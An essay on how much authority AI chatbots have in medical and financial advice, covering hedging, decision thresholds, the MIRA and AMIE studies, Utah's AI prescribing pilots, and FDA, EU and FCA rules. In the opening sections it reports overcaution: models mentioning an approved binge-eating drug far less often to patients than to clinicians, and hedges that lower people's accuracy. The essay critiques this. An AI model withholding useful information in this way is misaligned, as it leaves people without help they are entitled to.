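If a chatbot hedges every answer, readers can reasonably learn to ignore the hedges. In *Wrong with Confidence*, models hedged about 2.2 times as often in wrong answers as in right ones. If one answer in ten is wrong, an answer hedged at those rates has about a 20% chance of being wrong, compared with 10% if every answer is hedged. It is less certain whether people do ignore chatbot warnings after months of use, because Zhou and colleagues showed participants their cards only once and the other experiments were also short.

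Overly cautious answers can also leave out useful information. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. Flathers and colleagues described the same case to models in the voice of a clinician, a relative or the patient, and asked for recommendations. The models recommended the drug in 92% of answers to clinicians, 36% to relatives and 18% to patients. When the patient asked specifically about medication, the figure rose to 79%, but someone who has never heard of a drug for the condition may not think to ask. The audit did not define correct answers, and starting with therapy may be reasonable. Still, it is hard to justify mentioning a treatment so much less often to patients than to clinicians.

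Sharma and colleagues recommend a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the situation is. In an emergency, a disclaimer could do harm. In Kim's experiment, first-person hedges on correct answers lowered people's accuracy by 3 points, and impersonal hedges lowered it by 12. If a hedge had a similar effect on a correct instruction to call an ambulance, some people who needed one would stay at home.

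A chatbot can admit that it doesn't know the cause and still be firm about what to do: "Call an ambulance now. A headache this sudden and severe can mean bleeding around the brain, and I can't rule that out here." The uncertainty is a reason to go to the hospital, because only an examination or scan can settle it. Adding "but I'm not a doctor and may be wrong" would give a reluctant person a reason to wait.

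## Who may diagnose or decide

Few people would object to a chatbot telling someone with a sudden, severe headache to call an ambulance, which is firm advice but not a diagnosis. Many would object if it said that the headache was a migraine and the person could stay at home. That could seem out of place even if the chatbot were right, so the objection can't be only about accuracy.

### Four kinds of authority

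"Authority" can mean at least four things. A good doctor usually has all of them at once, which makes them easy to confuse.

| Kind of authority | What it depends on | Who or what might lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Being likely to be right | A good record on questions of this kind | A newly qualified doctor faced with a disease they have never seen |
| Being reasonable to defer to | Whether this person would do better by following the answer than by using their own judgment or another source | An accurate chatbot, when the user has left out the symptom that matters |
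| Being permitted to act | A licence or other official permission | A retired surgeon who knows the right drug but can no longer prescribe it |
| Being answerable for error | A duty to explain mistakes and make up for them, with something to lose | A well-informed neighbour who gives advice over the fence |

Whether it is reasonable to defer to a source depends on its accuracy and on the alternatives. Suppose an app names rashes correctly 80% of the time. Someone who would guess right 40% of the time is better off following it if they have nobody else to ask. But if a dermatologist who is right 95% of the time can see them this afternoon, they should wait.

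A chatbot may be right about many health questions, and a person with no better source may reasonably defer to it. But it has no licence to lose, and a user harmed by following its advice usually has no professional to hold responsible.

### The case against presenting an answer as a verdict

A verdict is an answer presented as settled, such as "You have a fracture". The argument against giving a chatbot's answer this form has three premises:

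1. A verdict signals that someone has made the checks the question needs and will answer for the result.
2. In ordinary use, neither is true of a chatbot's answer.
3. People act on the signal, for example by skipping checks they would otherwise have made.

If all three hold, a chatbot that delivers verdicts leads people to take risks they haven't knowingly accepted, even when its answer is correct. Similarly, an inspector's stamp on an uninspected bridge is misleading even if the bridge is sound.

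The checks needed for a verdict can be on either the person or the method, provided someone has tested the method on the same question and in people like the one being assessed. For example, a home pregnancy test displays "pregnant" although nobody has examined the user, and most people accept that as a verdict. The manufacturer has tested the product on that one question, knows how often it is wrong, and is responsible for faulty tests.

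Developers do test chatbots on health questions, but these tests measure average performance on a chosen set of cases. Nobody has measured how often people who make entries like those in the invented burnout app actually have burnout, so neither kind of check supports the app's message.

Software can also hide a model's uncertainty. Gitau describes a model that gives a bone marrow cell a 52% chance of being a plasma cell and a 48% chance of being a different immune cell. If the software shows only the likelier label, the doctor reads "plasma cell" and cannot tell that the two probabilities were nearly equal. That label could contribute to a cancer diagnosis and chemotherapy.

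The evidence on whether people act on the signal is mixed. Some people skipped a medical visit because of an AI answer, according to Gallup, but most people who used AI to choose a financial product compared its advice with other sources. The argument doesn't require everyone to trust AI too easily, though, because so many people ask chatbots about their health that even a small share is a large number.

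Training doesn't remove the problem either. According to Gitau, *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. All three conditions apply to specialists who examine bone marrow. Gitau adds that specialists who leave routine samples to software may slowly lose the skill they need to notice its mistakes.

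Under this argument, a chatbot may still give an answer, but there are limits on how it should present it. For example, it could say, "This sounds most like a sprain, but only an X-ray can rule out a fracture," which gives the user useful information and makes clear which check is still missing.

### Why a likelihood does not settle a decision

Even a perfect probability doesn't determine what a person should do. Let *p* be the probability that someone has a condition. Let *B* be the benefit of acting if they have it, and *C* the cost of acting if they don't. Acting is worthwhile on average when the expected benefit exceeds the expected cost:

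p × B > (1 − p) × C

Moving the terms that contain *p* to one side gives p × (B + C) > C, so the person should act when:

p > C / (B + C)

Suppose two women have calf pain after a long flight, and a chatbot correctly puts each woman's chance of a blood clot at 3%. Finding a clot early would be worth 99 units to either of them. One lives next to a hospital, so she would lose 1 unit by making a needless visit. The other would have to drive for three hours, give up a day's pay and leave her disabled father alone, which she counts as a loss of 10 units.

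| | Lives next to the hospital | Lives three hours away |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a needless visit (C) | 1 | 10 |
| Benefit of a needed visit (B) | 99 | 99 |
| Threshold, C / (B + C) | 1 / 100 = 1% | 10 / 109 = about 9% |
| Average result of going, at a 3% risk | 2.97 − 0.97 = +2.0 | 2.97 − 9.7 = −6.7 |

The same 3% probability justifies the visit for one woman but not for the other. Neither has made a mistake about medicine, and a chatbot that gave both the same advice would be wrong about one of them. It could help the second woman more by looking for ways to make the visit easier, such as a clinic near her home or a neighbour who could sit with her father. If the burden of going fell to 3 units, her threshold would drop to just under 3% and the visit would become worthwhile.

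The rule also shows when a more exact probability would be useful. If the true risk could be anywhere from 2% to 5%, the advice to both women stays the same, because the whole range lies between 1% and 9%. The second woman gains more from thinking about her costs than from a better estimate of her risk.

Software that shows only the most likely label applies its own threshold. With two possible labels, it picks whichever has a probability above 50%, which makes sense only if both kinds of error are equally bad. The confidence target that Kalai and colleagues proposed for scoring models follows the same formula.

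Real choices are more complicated because a person can wait a day, take a cheap test first or combine several treatments, and because few people can put numbers on their values. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026) notes that early attempts to apply decision theory to medicine focused on choices with clear right answers, such as whether to operate on someone with sudden, severe abdominal pain. Still, every recommendation to act or wait implies some threshold for acting, even if no one has worked it out.

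Doctors don't know a patient's costs either unless they ask, so their authority to diagnose doesn't give them authority over the whole decision. But the patient doesn't always have the final say. Unnecessary antibiotics make resistant bacteria more likely, which harms other people. This is one reason patients need a doctor's agreement to get antibiotics.

### Systems that matched or beat doctors

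The strongest argument against reserving medical judgments for doctors is that AI may now make them better. In June 2026, *Nature* published two studies of AI systems for managing patients. Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026) reports that a system called MIRA reached the correct diagnosis in nearly 88% of cases, compared with 78% for a panel of physicians.

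MIRA works inside a sealed copy of a hospital's electronic records. According to Nature Asia, the researchers gave it more than 500 real emergency department cases. MIRA questioned a second AI program, which played the patient and gave answers that matched the original notes. MIRA could then order tests, read the results, prescribe drugs and admit the patient, choosing from more than 85,000 options.

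The other system, Google's AMIE, was compared with 21 primary care doctors on 100 invented cases, each spanning several visits. Actors played the patients and communicated by text. AMIE did as well as the doctors, and sometimes better, at choosing treatments, ordering tests and following clinical guidelines. At least for scripted patients, these results count against the view of Andrew Parsons, a physician who argues in The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options.

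Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told Science Media Centre Spain that MIRA's lead over the doctors came mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis. MIRA and the doctors both did worst on pneumonia and urinary tract infections, which are much more common reasons to visit an emergency department, and the gap between them was smallest there. MIRA ordered about twice as many blood tests as the doctors did, and the extra information may explain part of its advantage.

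The comparison group was small. Eric Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, counts only four board-certified physicians and eight conditions. The journal's referees raised further problems with the first version of the MIRA paper, *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026):

- The researchers had removed patients whose diagnosis was ambiguous, though such patients are common in emergency departments.
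- Every patient in the data had gone on to a hospital bed, so the test could not show whether the system would recognise someone who should go home.
- The reference standard was the diagnosis at discharge, which may depend on facts that nobody had when the patient arrived.
- On prescribing, the system scored 94.6% and the doctors 5.1%, largely because the scoring gave no credit to doctors who wrote "continue home meds" instead of listing every drug.

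The AMIE study was randomised, and its assessors did not know whether a doctor or AMIE had produced each plan. But Xing pointed out that in an earlier study with real patients, doctors' plans had been more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona National Supercomputing Centre doubted that following guidelines more closely is always an advantage, since real patients often need a doctor to depart from them. A guideline applies one threshold to everyone, but the woman three hours from the hospital may have good reason to choose differently.

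These limits are unlikely to keep doctors ahead for long. According to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*, both systems ran on models that were already outdated. On one of the tests in the AMIE paper, general-purpose models with no medical training scored about as well as AMIE, so the ability may come from general progress in AI and also be available in ordinary chatbots. It is sensible to assume that AI will diagnose many conditions more accurately than the average doctor, if it doesn't already.

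That would show that AI is likely to be right, but MIRA reached its 88% after taking a history and receiving examination findings, blood results and scans. These are the checks that a verdict implies. Someone who types two symptoms into a phone gets an answer without those checks, even if the model is the same. The Oxford trial showed how far results can fall when ordinary people have to supply the facts themselves.

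People can benefit from a system's higher accuracy without accepting its output as final. In earlier research described in the AMIE paper, general cardiologists worked on complex cases with AMIE's help. Their plans improved in 64% of cases and got worse in 3%. The cardiologists were still free to reject AMIE's suggestions and remained responsible for what they chose.

### When there is no doctor to ask

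Many people can't have a cardiologist check an AI's suggestion. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) cites a projected shortage of up to 86,000 physicians in the United States by 2036 and an average wait of about 26 days for new patients. Someone who can't afford a visit can't follow the advice to "ask your doctor" and will get no further answer after the chatbot's.

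An honest interpretation partly answers this objection. A person without a doctor can still learn what their symptoms most likely mean, what would make them urgent and which cheap test would help. They also need to know, more than anyone, which checks haven't been done, because nobody else will do them.

But information isn't always enough. Someone whose blood pressure tablets run out on Friday already knows their diagnosis and their medication. They need a prescription. When software isn't allowed to prescribe, some people go without treatment, and the harm to them may well exceed the harm from the errors the software would make. Utah has set out to measure whether software can safely do some prescribing.

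### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah law lets a state office suspend a particular rule for one company for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions, so the state can study a product under supervision. The first medical pilot went to Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that the pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician.

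In the first phase, a physician approves every renewal before it reaches a pharmacy. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that over five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The sample was small, and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another, and the disagreements generally carried mild risk.

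Doctors have disagreed about the pilot. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend it. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care. The state refused because physicians were still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). In Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), Robert Steinbrook of the consumer group Public Citizen called the programme "a dangerous first step", while Lance Downing, a Stanford physician, saw no major risk in it.

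A harder case followed on 5 October 2026, when Utah approved an AI from Nolla Health that issues first prescriptions for acne. Unlike Doctronic's AI, it has to diagnose the patient before it chooses a drug. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month.

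Nolla's AI gains independence in stages, which ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) sets out:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The AI prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
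| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral to a human |

To advance, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. (ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a slightly different schedule, with one physician in the first stage and a weekly sample in the last.)

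The AI can choose only from a short list of creams and gels. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists cases that the AI must block or pass to a human, including patients who are under 18, have severe acne, or are pregnant or breastfeeding. The pregnancy rule matters because tretinoin, one of the permitted drugs, belongs to a family that doctors usually avoid in pregnancy.

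The pilot deals with each kind of authority separately. Physicians conduct reviews to test whether the AI is likely to be right. The state permits one product to do one task and can withdraw that permission at any time. A licensed physician is the prescriber of record for every prescription. The company must insure itself against malpractice claims or set money aside for them, and it must not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in its terms of use. A patient therefore has better grounds for deferring to this app than to a general chatbot that gives the same answer.

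Utah also demands more evidence when the possible harm is greater and harder to undo, which is another form of the action threshold. If the app prescribes an acne cream to someone who doesn't need it, they will probably have some irritation and lose a few dollars, so an occasional error is tolerable. The same error rate would be unacceptable for a drug that can stop the heart, and Utah has removed flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from Doctronic's list.

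### What agreement with doctors can prove

The early stages include too few patients to rule out uncommon serious reactions. If 3% of patients would have such a reaction, the chance of seeing none in 100 patients would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. A first stage with no serious reactions therefore rules out only rates above roughly 3%, and 500 patients without one rule out only rates above about 0.6%. The test of agreement is fairly strict by comparison, because an AI with a true agreement rate of 90% with physicians would have only about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100.

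The last stage could miss rare mistakes that cause no obvious side effect. If five patients receive the wrong cream and nobody complains, a 10% sample has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including none of them. A larger sample would find more, but would take up more of the physicians' time, which the pilot is supposed to save.

Agreement is also an imperfect reference standard, because physicians who review only the photographs and answers the app collected can miss the same things as the AI. Physicians who see the AI's recommendation before forming their own view may also be drawn towards it, as Gitau's account of automation bias predicts. Having two reviewers stops them from influencing each other, but the AI can still influence both. It would be better for them to choose a treatment before seeing the AI's and then compare the two. The same doubt applies to Nolla's own figure that clinicians agreed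 with over 96% of the AI's recommendations before the pilot.

The state says it also checks key figures itself and that outside auditors review decisions and test the safeguards. The regular reports it describes cover agreement, safety, referrals and complaints, but not whether patients' skin improved or whether people who would otherwise have gone untreated got care, which is the main reason for running the pilot.

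Accountability weakens in the last stage, where most prescriptions carry the name of a physician who has never looked at the case. Similarly, nurses and pharmacists give vaccines under standing orders that a doctor has signed in advance and remains responsible for. The arrangement works if the physician can change the AI's rules or stop it from prescribing, but without that power the physician would only be there to take the blame.

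Utah has corrected one weakness in the staging of its AI prescription renewal pilot. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* describes the original plan, under which physicians would review the first 250 patients' renewals in advance and the next 1,000 afterwards, whatever the drug. Each group of drugs now needs its own 250 prescriptions before it can move to the next stage, so a good record with blood pressure tablets no longer counts towards loosening the review of antidepressants.

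The office says that pilot programs gain independence "on evidence, not on schedule". By that principle, software could eventually give a result that no human has checked, as a pregnancy test does. It would have to address a narrow question, its errors would have to be known and its limits enforced, and someone would have to be able to stop it and be accountable for it. An AI that answers questions about any illness can't earn this independence all at once, because a good record on acne doesn't show that it can assess chest pain.

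Even a separate pilot might not help with some questions. In the DSM-5 field trials, clinicians agreed on major depression only slightly more often than they would have by chance. If a second clinician had to match the first on that diagnosis 95% of the time, they would probably fail, and an AI held to the same standard would probably never get past the first stage.

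## Where the law separates information from advice

Utah gave two companies' software permission to prescribe. General chatbots have no such permission, and whether they need it depends on how the law classifies what they do. The main legal tests are based on the maker's intended use for the product, whether a recommendation is tailored to a person, and whether the product implies that a licensed person is behind it, regardless of whether its answers are right.

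### Wellness and medicine in the United States

Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers that intent from the maker's claims, the product's design and how the company sells it. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempted some software, including programs that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease.

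The FDA revised its guidance on wellness products and medical software in January 2026. Under *General Wellness: Policy for Low Risk Devices*, a non-invasive wearable can now estimate blood pressure and still count as a wellness product. The maker must validate any clinical-looking values and must not offer the product for diagnosis or as a substitute for an authorised device. The product may tell users that seeing a health professional could help, but it must not name a disease, call a reading abnormal or recommend treatment.

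*Clinical Decision Support Software* covers programs that recommend a diagnosis or treatment. Such a program avoids regulation as a device only if it advises a health professional, lets that person review the basis for its recommendation, and doesn't analyse medical images or signals from the body. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify, however accurate it is, so the same recommendation can need FDA review when a patient sees it but not when a doctor does. This makes some sense, because a doctor is more likely to notice a mistake.

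A dispute between the FDA and WHOOP, which makes a fitness wristband, showed how hard it can be to separate wellness from medicine. WHOOP had added a feature that estimated users' blood pressure daily. The company called it a wellness feature and told users it was not for medical use. In a warning letter dated 14 July 2025, the FDA called the feature an unauthorised medical device. The agency reasoned that estimating blood pressure is inherently associated with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, that a wrong estimate could do serious harm, and that a disclaimer didn't change this.

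WHOOP kept the feature and argued that people can use blood pressure, like heart rate, to understand their sleep and performance. Six months later, the FDA moved towards that view. The examples of wellness products in its revised guidance include a wristband that reports blood pressure, sleep and pulse to help users assess their activity and recovery. The FDA now gives more weight to the stated purpose of a measurement, but it still limits what a product can tell the user about the result.

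### Licences, therapy and European device law

California's AB 489, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits AI developers and deployers from using titles or phrases that imply the advice comes from a licensed health professional. A chatbot that signs its answers "Dr" would break this law, but it might not if it gave the same advice without the title.

Illinois instead restricts what AI does. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, reserves therapy for licensed professionals. Therapists can use AI for paperwork and to draft treatment plans, which they must approve, but the AI may not hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Fines reach $10,000 per violation. The law exempts self-help material that doesn't claim to be therapy, so the way a company describes its product still matters.

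The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, adopted in 2017, also classifies software by the maker's intended purpose, as shown by the product's labels, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation. Software for general well-being is not a medical device. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment generally belongs to class IIa or higher, and an independent body must assess it before sale. The class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause.

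The EU's AI Act of 2024 also classes AI in devices that need this independent assessment as high-risk, which adds requirements such as data quality and human oversight. Lawmakers have postponed those requirements to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The device rules still apply in the meantime, so a company can't sell an unassessed diagnostic app.

### One sentence about blood pressure

Suppose an app for a wearable tells its user, "Your readings suggest hypertension, so cut your dose." The rules would probably apply as follows:

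| Rule | What it depends on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FDA wellness policy | Whether the app names a disease or guides treatment | It does both, so it is not a wellness product |
| FDA decision-support exemption | Whether the advice is for a health professional | It is for the patient, so the exemption does not apply |
| California's AB 489 | Whether the app implies that a licensed person is advising | Allowed, unless the app adds a title such as "Dr" |
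| Illinois therapy law | Whether the app provides therapy | Does not apply to advice about blood pressure |
| EU device regulation | Whether the maker intends the app to inform diagnosis or treatment | A medical device, in class IIa or higher |

This advice is probably backwards for someone who takes tablets to lower their blood pressure, since high readings are a reason to consider a larger dose. A smaller dose might be sensible for someone on a stimulant that raises blood pressure, but the legal result is the same in both cases.

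The maker could comply with the wellness policy by displaying only "A check with a health professional may help". That removes the dangerous instruction, but without the name of the condition, the user wouldn't know what to have checked. Apple can use the word "hypertension" in its watch notices because it tested the feature and obtained FDA clearance.

The result is less certain if a general-purpose chatbot writes the sentence. Its developer can argue that it built a tool for answering any question, not a device for managing blood pressure. That argument weakens when the developer adds a health section and invites users to connect their medical records, because the design then suggests a more specific purpose.

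### Guidance and regulated advice in the UK

UK financial law also separates facts from recommendations. A firm needs FCA authorisation to carry out certain activities "by way of business", which Mills explains as meaning continuously and for commercial purposes. Advising on investments is one of these activities.

According to the FCA's *PERG 8.28 Advice or information*, part of its manual on what it regulates, advice requires an element of opinion and is in effect a recommendation to do something, while information consists of facts or figures. An earlier edition, *Advice or information* (2019), lists items that are often information, such as share prices, a comparison of risks and benefits, or an alert that a share has reached a certain price. These can become advice if the circumstances give them "the force of a recommendation", so a label such as "for information only" doesn't determine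 whether something is advice.

The law also distinguishes a *personal recommendation*, which takes account of someone's circumstances, from other advice about investments. Both can be regulated, but according to the FCA, most authorised firms that offer only guidance have not needed permission to advise on investments since January 2018. The FCA's *Examples of what is and is not a personal recommendation and advice* (2023) therefore covers separately whether something would be regulated advice if it came from a firm without the appropriate authorisation. So the rules can be stricter for an AI company with no authorisation than for a bank.

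Suppose a 58-year-old woman pastes her pension statement into a chatbot and asks what to do. Here are three possible answers, which mention an invented fund:

| Answer | Opinion? | Based on her circumstances? | Likely status under the general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your pension is worth £84,000 and the yearly charge is 0.9%." | No | Only as facts from her statement | Information |
| "The Northfield Bond Fund is a good choice for people near retirement." | Yes | No | Guidance from most authorised firms, but possibly regulated advice from an unauthorised business |
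| "You retire in five years and still owe £30,000, so move your pension into the Northfield Bond Fund." | Yes | Yes | Personal recommendation |

A human adviser would need authorisation to give the third answer, and the woman could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service if the advice was unsuitable. An app built to give pension advice would probably also need authorisation, but the FCA treats the same answer from ChatGPT differently.

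### The FCA's position on chatbots

In a March 2026 report on the limits of its powers, the FCA wrote that people who use general-purpose models "aren't receiving regulated advice". They therefore have no access to the ombudsman or to the Financial Services Compensation Scheme, which pays customers of authorised firms that fail. The FCA reasons that these models "aren't set up" to help with financial advice or decisions, while a model deployed specifically to give financial advice probably does fall under its rules. Slaughter and May's *Financial Regulation Weekly Bulletin* (2026) reports that the ombudsman has also said "advice" from AI platforms is outside its remit.

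Many people do not know that they lack regulatory protection when they take financial advice from general-purpose AI tools. In the April survey that found about 26% of consumers trust these tools for financial advice, participants considered a case in which one had advised someone on investments. Only 40% correctly answered that there was no formal route to redress, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA's *Young investors trust AI more than TV or celebrities* reports a survey of 666 people aged 18 to 40 who had investments or were considering them. Of these, 44% wrongly believed that financial information from AI was regulated, and 32% expected compensation if it went wrong, although 73% knew that AI could be inaccurate.

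Mills concluded in July 2026 that regulating activities, whatever the technology, remained broadly sound, but saw three pressures on this approach. Chatbots influence financial decisions without clearly carrying out a regulated activity. Authorised firms have to follow rules that AI companies with similar influence do not. And as AI companies add subscriptions, referral fees and paid placement, they may come to operate much like regulated firms before regulators adapt. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that Mills also thought a chatbot's recommendations could start to look like regulated advice if they were continuous and tailored to the user.

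The review asked the FCA to consider studying the use and effects of chatbots within three to six months, a period that ends in early January 2027, but did not recommend regulating them immediately. After the study, the FCA could change its guidance, ask the government to extend its powers or leave the rules as they are. For the longer term, Mills recommended seeking more direct powers, including over specific activities by companies that the FCA does not fully authorise.

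By October, the FCA had made clear that it preferred to explain the existing boundary. Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026) reports that Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, stressed that it would not advocate new legislation on AI. Three days earlier, on 19 October, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, had given the speech *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). According to Professional Adviser, she said the FCA's answer was "not simply to expand our remit".

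Rusu asked AI providers for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", but the FCA set no deadline, according to EconoTimes. There is little evidence that general disclaimers improve people's decisions. A notice that users cannot claim compensation could still be useful because many do not know this, though it would not protect them.

### Whether chatbots already give regulated advice

Gareth Fatchett, a lawyer, thinks the FCA's position "deserves serious scrutiny". Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, describes testing it by asking several widely available models for specific financial advice. He accepts that there are "genuine legal complications". The FCA's own guidance provides much of the case that such tools already give regulated advice:

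1. "Move your pension into this fund" expresses an opinion and recommends a course of action.
2. If the chatbot bases this on the user's age, debts and retirement date, the recommendation is personal.
3. The company runs the chatbot continuously and for profit.
4. A company that gives such advice by way of business needs authorisation, and the major AI companies offer these chatbots without it.

The third step is the most open to challenge. A company can run a chatbot as a business without being in the business of investment advice, since the same product also writes poems and corrects code. Mills wanted lawyers to examine how the "by way of business" test applies to general-purpose tools, so the question is evidently unsettled.

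The FCA's David Geale gave another reason for the distinction at a House of Lords hearing on 2 September. A peer had pointed out that ChatGPT now does some of what price comparison websites do, and the FCA regulates those websites. Insurance Post's *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* reports that Geale replied that people can buy through the websites, which earn something from the transaction, but "at the moment, you can't execute through the AI". He added that Parliament decides what the FCA regulates.

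His distinction helps explain why comparison websites are regulated, but it is a weak reason to deny that a recommendation is advice. A human adviser who tells a client to buy a fund has given advice even if the client buys it elsewhere. The distinction may also not last, because developers are building AI agents that can carry out transactions. In November, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (FCA, 2026), which covers its expectations of technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.

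The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 broadly defines an investment adviser as anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. It has several exceptions, including one for genuine publications of general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied that exception to newsletters that gave every subscriber the same impersonal advice. A chatbot that recommends a portfolio after asking about someone's income and debts does not fit the exception well. Its developer could still argue, as in the UK, that it sells access to a general tool and not investment advice.

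### What the providers' terms say

Users treat AI products as advisers, but the companies' terms often rule out that role. OpenAI's revised October 2025 usage policies prohibited using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical or legal advice, without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. After some journalists reported that ChatGPT would therefore stop discussing health, OpenAI said that the model's behaviour had not changed.

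Anthropic's usage policy, updated in September 2025, required a qualified professional to review the output of consumer products that use Claude for advice in areas such as health and finance. Google has told users not to rely on Gemini's responses as medical, legal or financial advice. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted how customers could use their models, while Google's warning left users responsible for deciding whether to rely on an answer.

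The products often give the kind of answer that the terms warn about. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not for diagnosis or treatment, but ChatGPT Health interpreted patients' blood results in the Mount Sinai test. GPT-5.2 gave personal recommendations on saving and investing in the simulation by Choukhmane and colleagues.

The terms may still be honest, since a company can want people to consult a professional and also build a model that helps those who can't. But someone who reads a detailed recommendation about their own pension has little reason to look on a separate page for a warning not to rely on it.

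### Labels or behaviour

There are good reasons to consider a product's stated purpose when deciding which rules apply. A company can then know the rules before launch, and regulators don't have to examine millions of conversations. If one personal recommendation were enough to make a chatbot a regulated adviser, developers might block most questions about money, which would hurt people who can't afford an adviser.

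Relying on labels also has a serious drawback, because a company can easily add "not financial advice" without changing the product. This puts authorised firms that accept responsibility at a disadvantage. Since April 2026, these firms have been able to offer *targeted support*, meaning suggestions for groups of customers with common characteristics. A general chatbot can tailor its answer to one person's debts and plans without the same duties. According to mallowstreet's *FCA urged to act on unregulated AI tools*, the savings industry body TISA has warned that people may act on unsuitable recommendations with no route to redress. The gap in protection is real, although TISA has a commercial interest in raising it because it represents firms that compete with these tools.

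Regulators should therefore give more weight to how a product behaves than to how it is labelled, and should judge its regular behaviour rather than one unusual answer. They could send a chatbot several hundred realistic questions about pensions and count how often it recommends a particular product based on personal facts. If it did so in 2 of 500 conversations, better safeguards might be enough. If it did so in 300, a disclaimer saying that the service doesn't give advice would be inaccurate. The regulator would need to repeat the test after major updates, because a new model can behave differently even if the terms of service stay the same.

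A product that regularly gives personal recommendations need not face every rule that applies to a human adviser. Mills suggests "graduated intervention tools", including powers for the government to regulate a specific activity without requiring full authorisation. A chatbot that explains pension charges might have no new duties, while one that often tells people which fund to buy might have to test its recommendations, keep records and offer a way to complain. An agent that moves the money itself would need stricter limits, because the user may not see a mistake until after the transfer.

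## Designing tools for recording and reflection

An app that helps people keep records and reflect on them needs much less authority than one that diagnoses illnesses or recommends funds. It still needs careful design, because a language model that tidies a diary can also add conclusions nobody has checked.

### Work that moves from the user to the model

*How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (Mirhosseini and Sefidgar, 2026) describes an established account of self-tracking as a five-stage process. Language models can now do some of the work in each stage.

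| Stage | What it involves | What a model can now do |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Deciding what to track and how | Turn "I want more energy" into a list of things to record |
| Collection | Recording the data | Make an entry from a conversation or a photo |
| Integration | Combining and analysing the data | Match sleep data with diary entries |
| Reflection | Reviewing the data to gain insight | Write an explanation of a bad day |
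| Action | Using the insight | Propose a bedtime or a spending limit |

A later version adds lapsing and resuming, because people often stop tracking and start again. Problems in an early stage also affect later ones. If nobody records coffee, no analysis will show that it keeps the user awake.

Zhu and colleagues point out that trackers used to show what had changed and leave the user to decide what it meant. Asking a model to interpret the data is riskier than asking it to do the arithmetic. The model can add up hours of sleep at least as well as the user can, but only the user knows that a neighbour's party kept them awake.

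Developers have few good tests of how well models support the whole process of self-tracking. Mirhosseini and Sefidgar examined 53,587 tasks from eight benchmarks and found that most involved analyzing data, such as working out how a measurement had changed over time. The benchmarks gave little coverage to the other stages and largely ignored the experience of tracking from start to finish. The total appears to include all 5,000 examples in HealthBench, few of which involve self-tracked data. A model could therefore score well without being tested on whether it suggests useful things to record or whether its users are still recording a month later.

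### An entry that shows its sources

Zhu and colleagues argue that these systems must distinguish what they observed, what they inferred and what remains unknown. One way to do this is to give every entry separate fields for measurements, the user's own words, inferences and unknowns. Each item also needs *provenance*, a record of where it came from, who or what produced it, and when.

Here is how the invented app could store the evidence behind "You are showing signs of burnout":

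| Field | Content | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Measured | About 5 hours of sleep on each of three nights; 2,140 steps on Wednesday | Phone, 3–5 March; software estimated sleep from movement and screen use |
| Said | "Felt flat" | User, typed on 5 March at 21:40 |
| Inferred | Short sleep may have contributed to feeling flat | Language model, 5 March at 21:41, from the entries above and general knowledge about sleep; unconfirmed |
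| Unknown | Whether the user was ill, what happened at work, whether the phone was with them all day | No entry |

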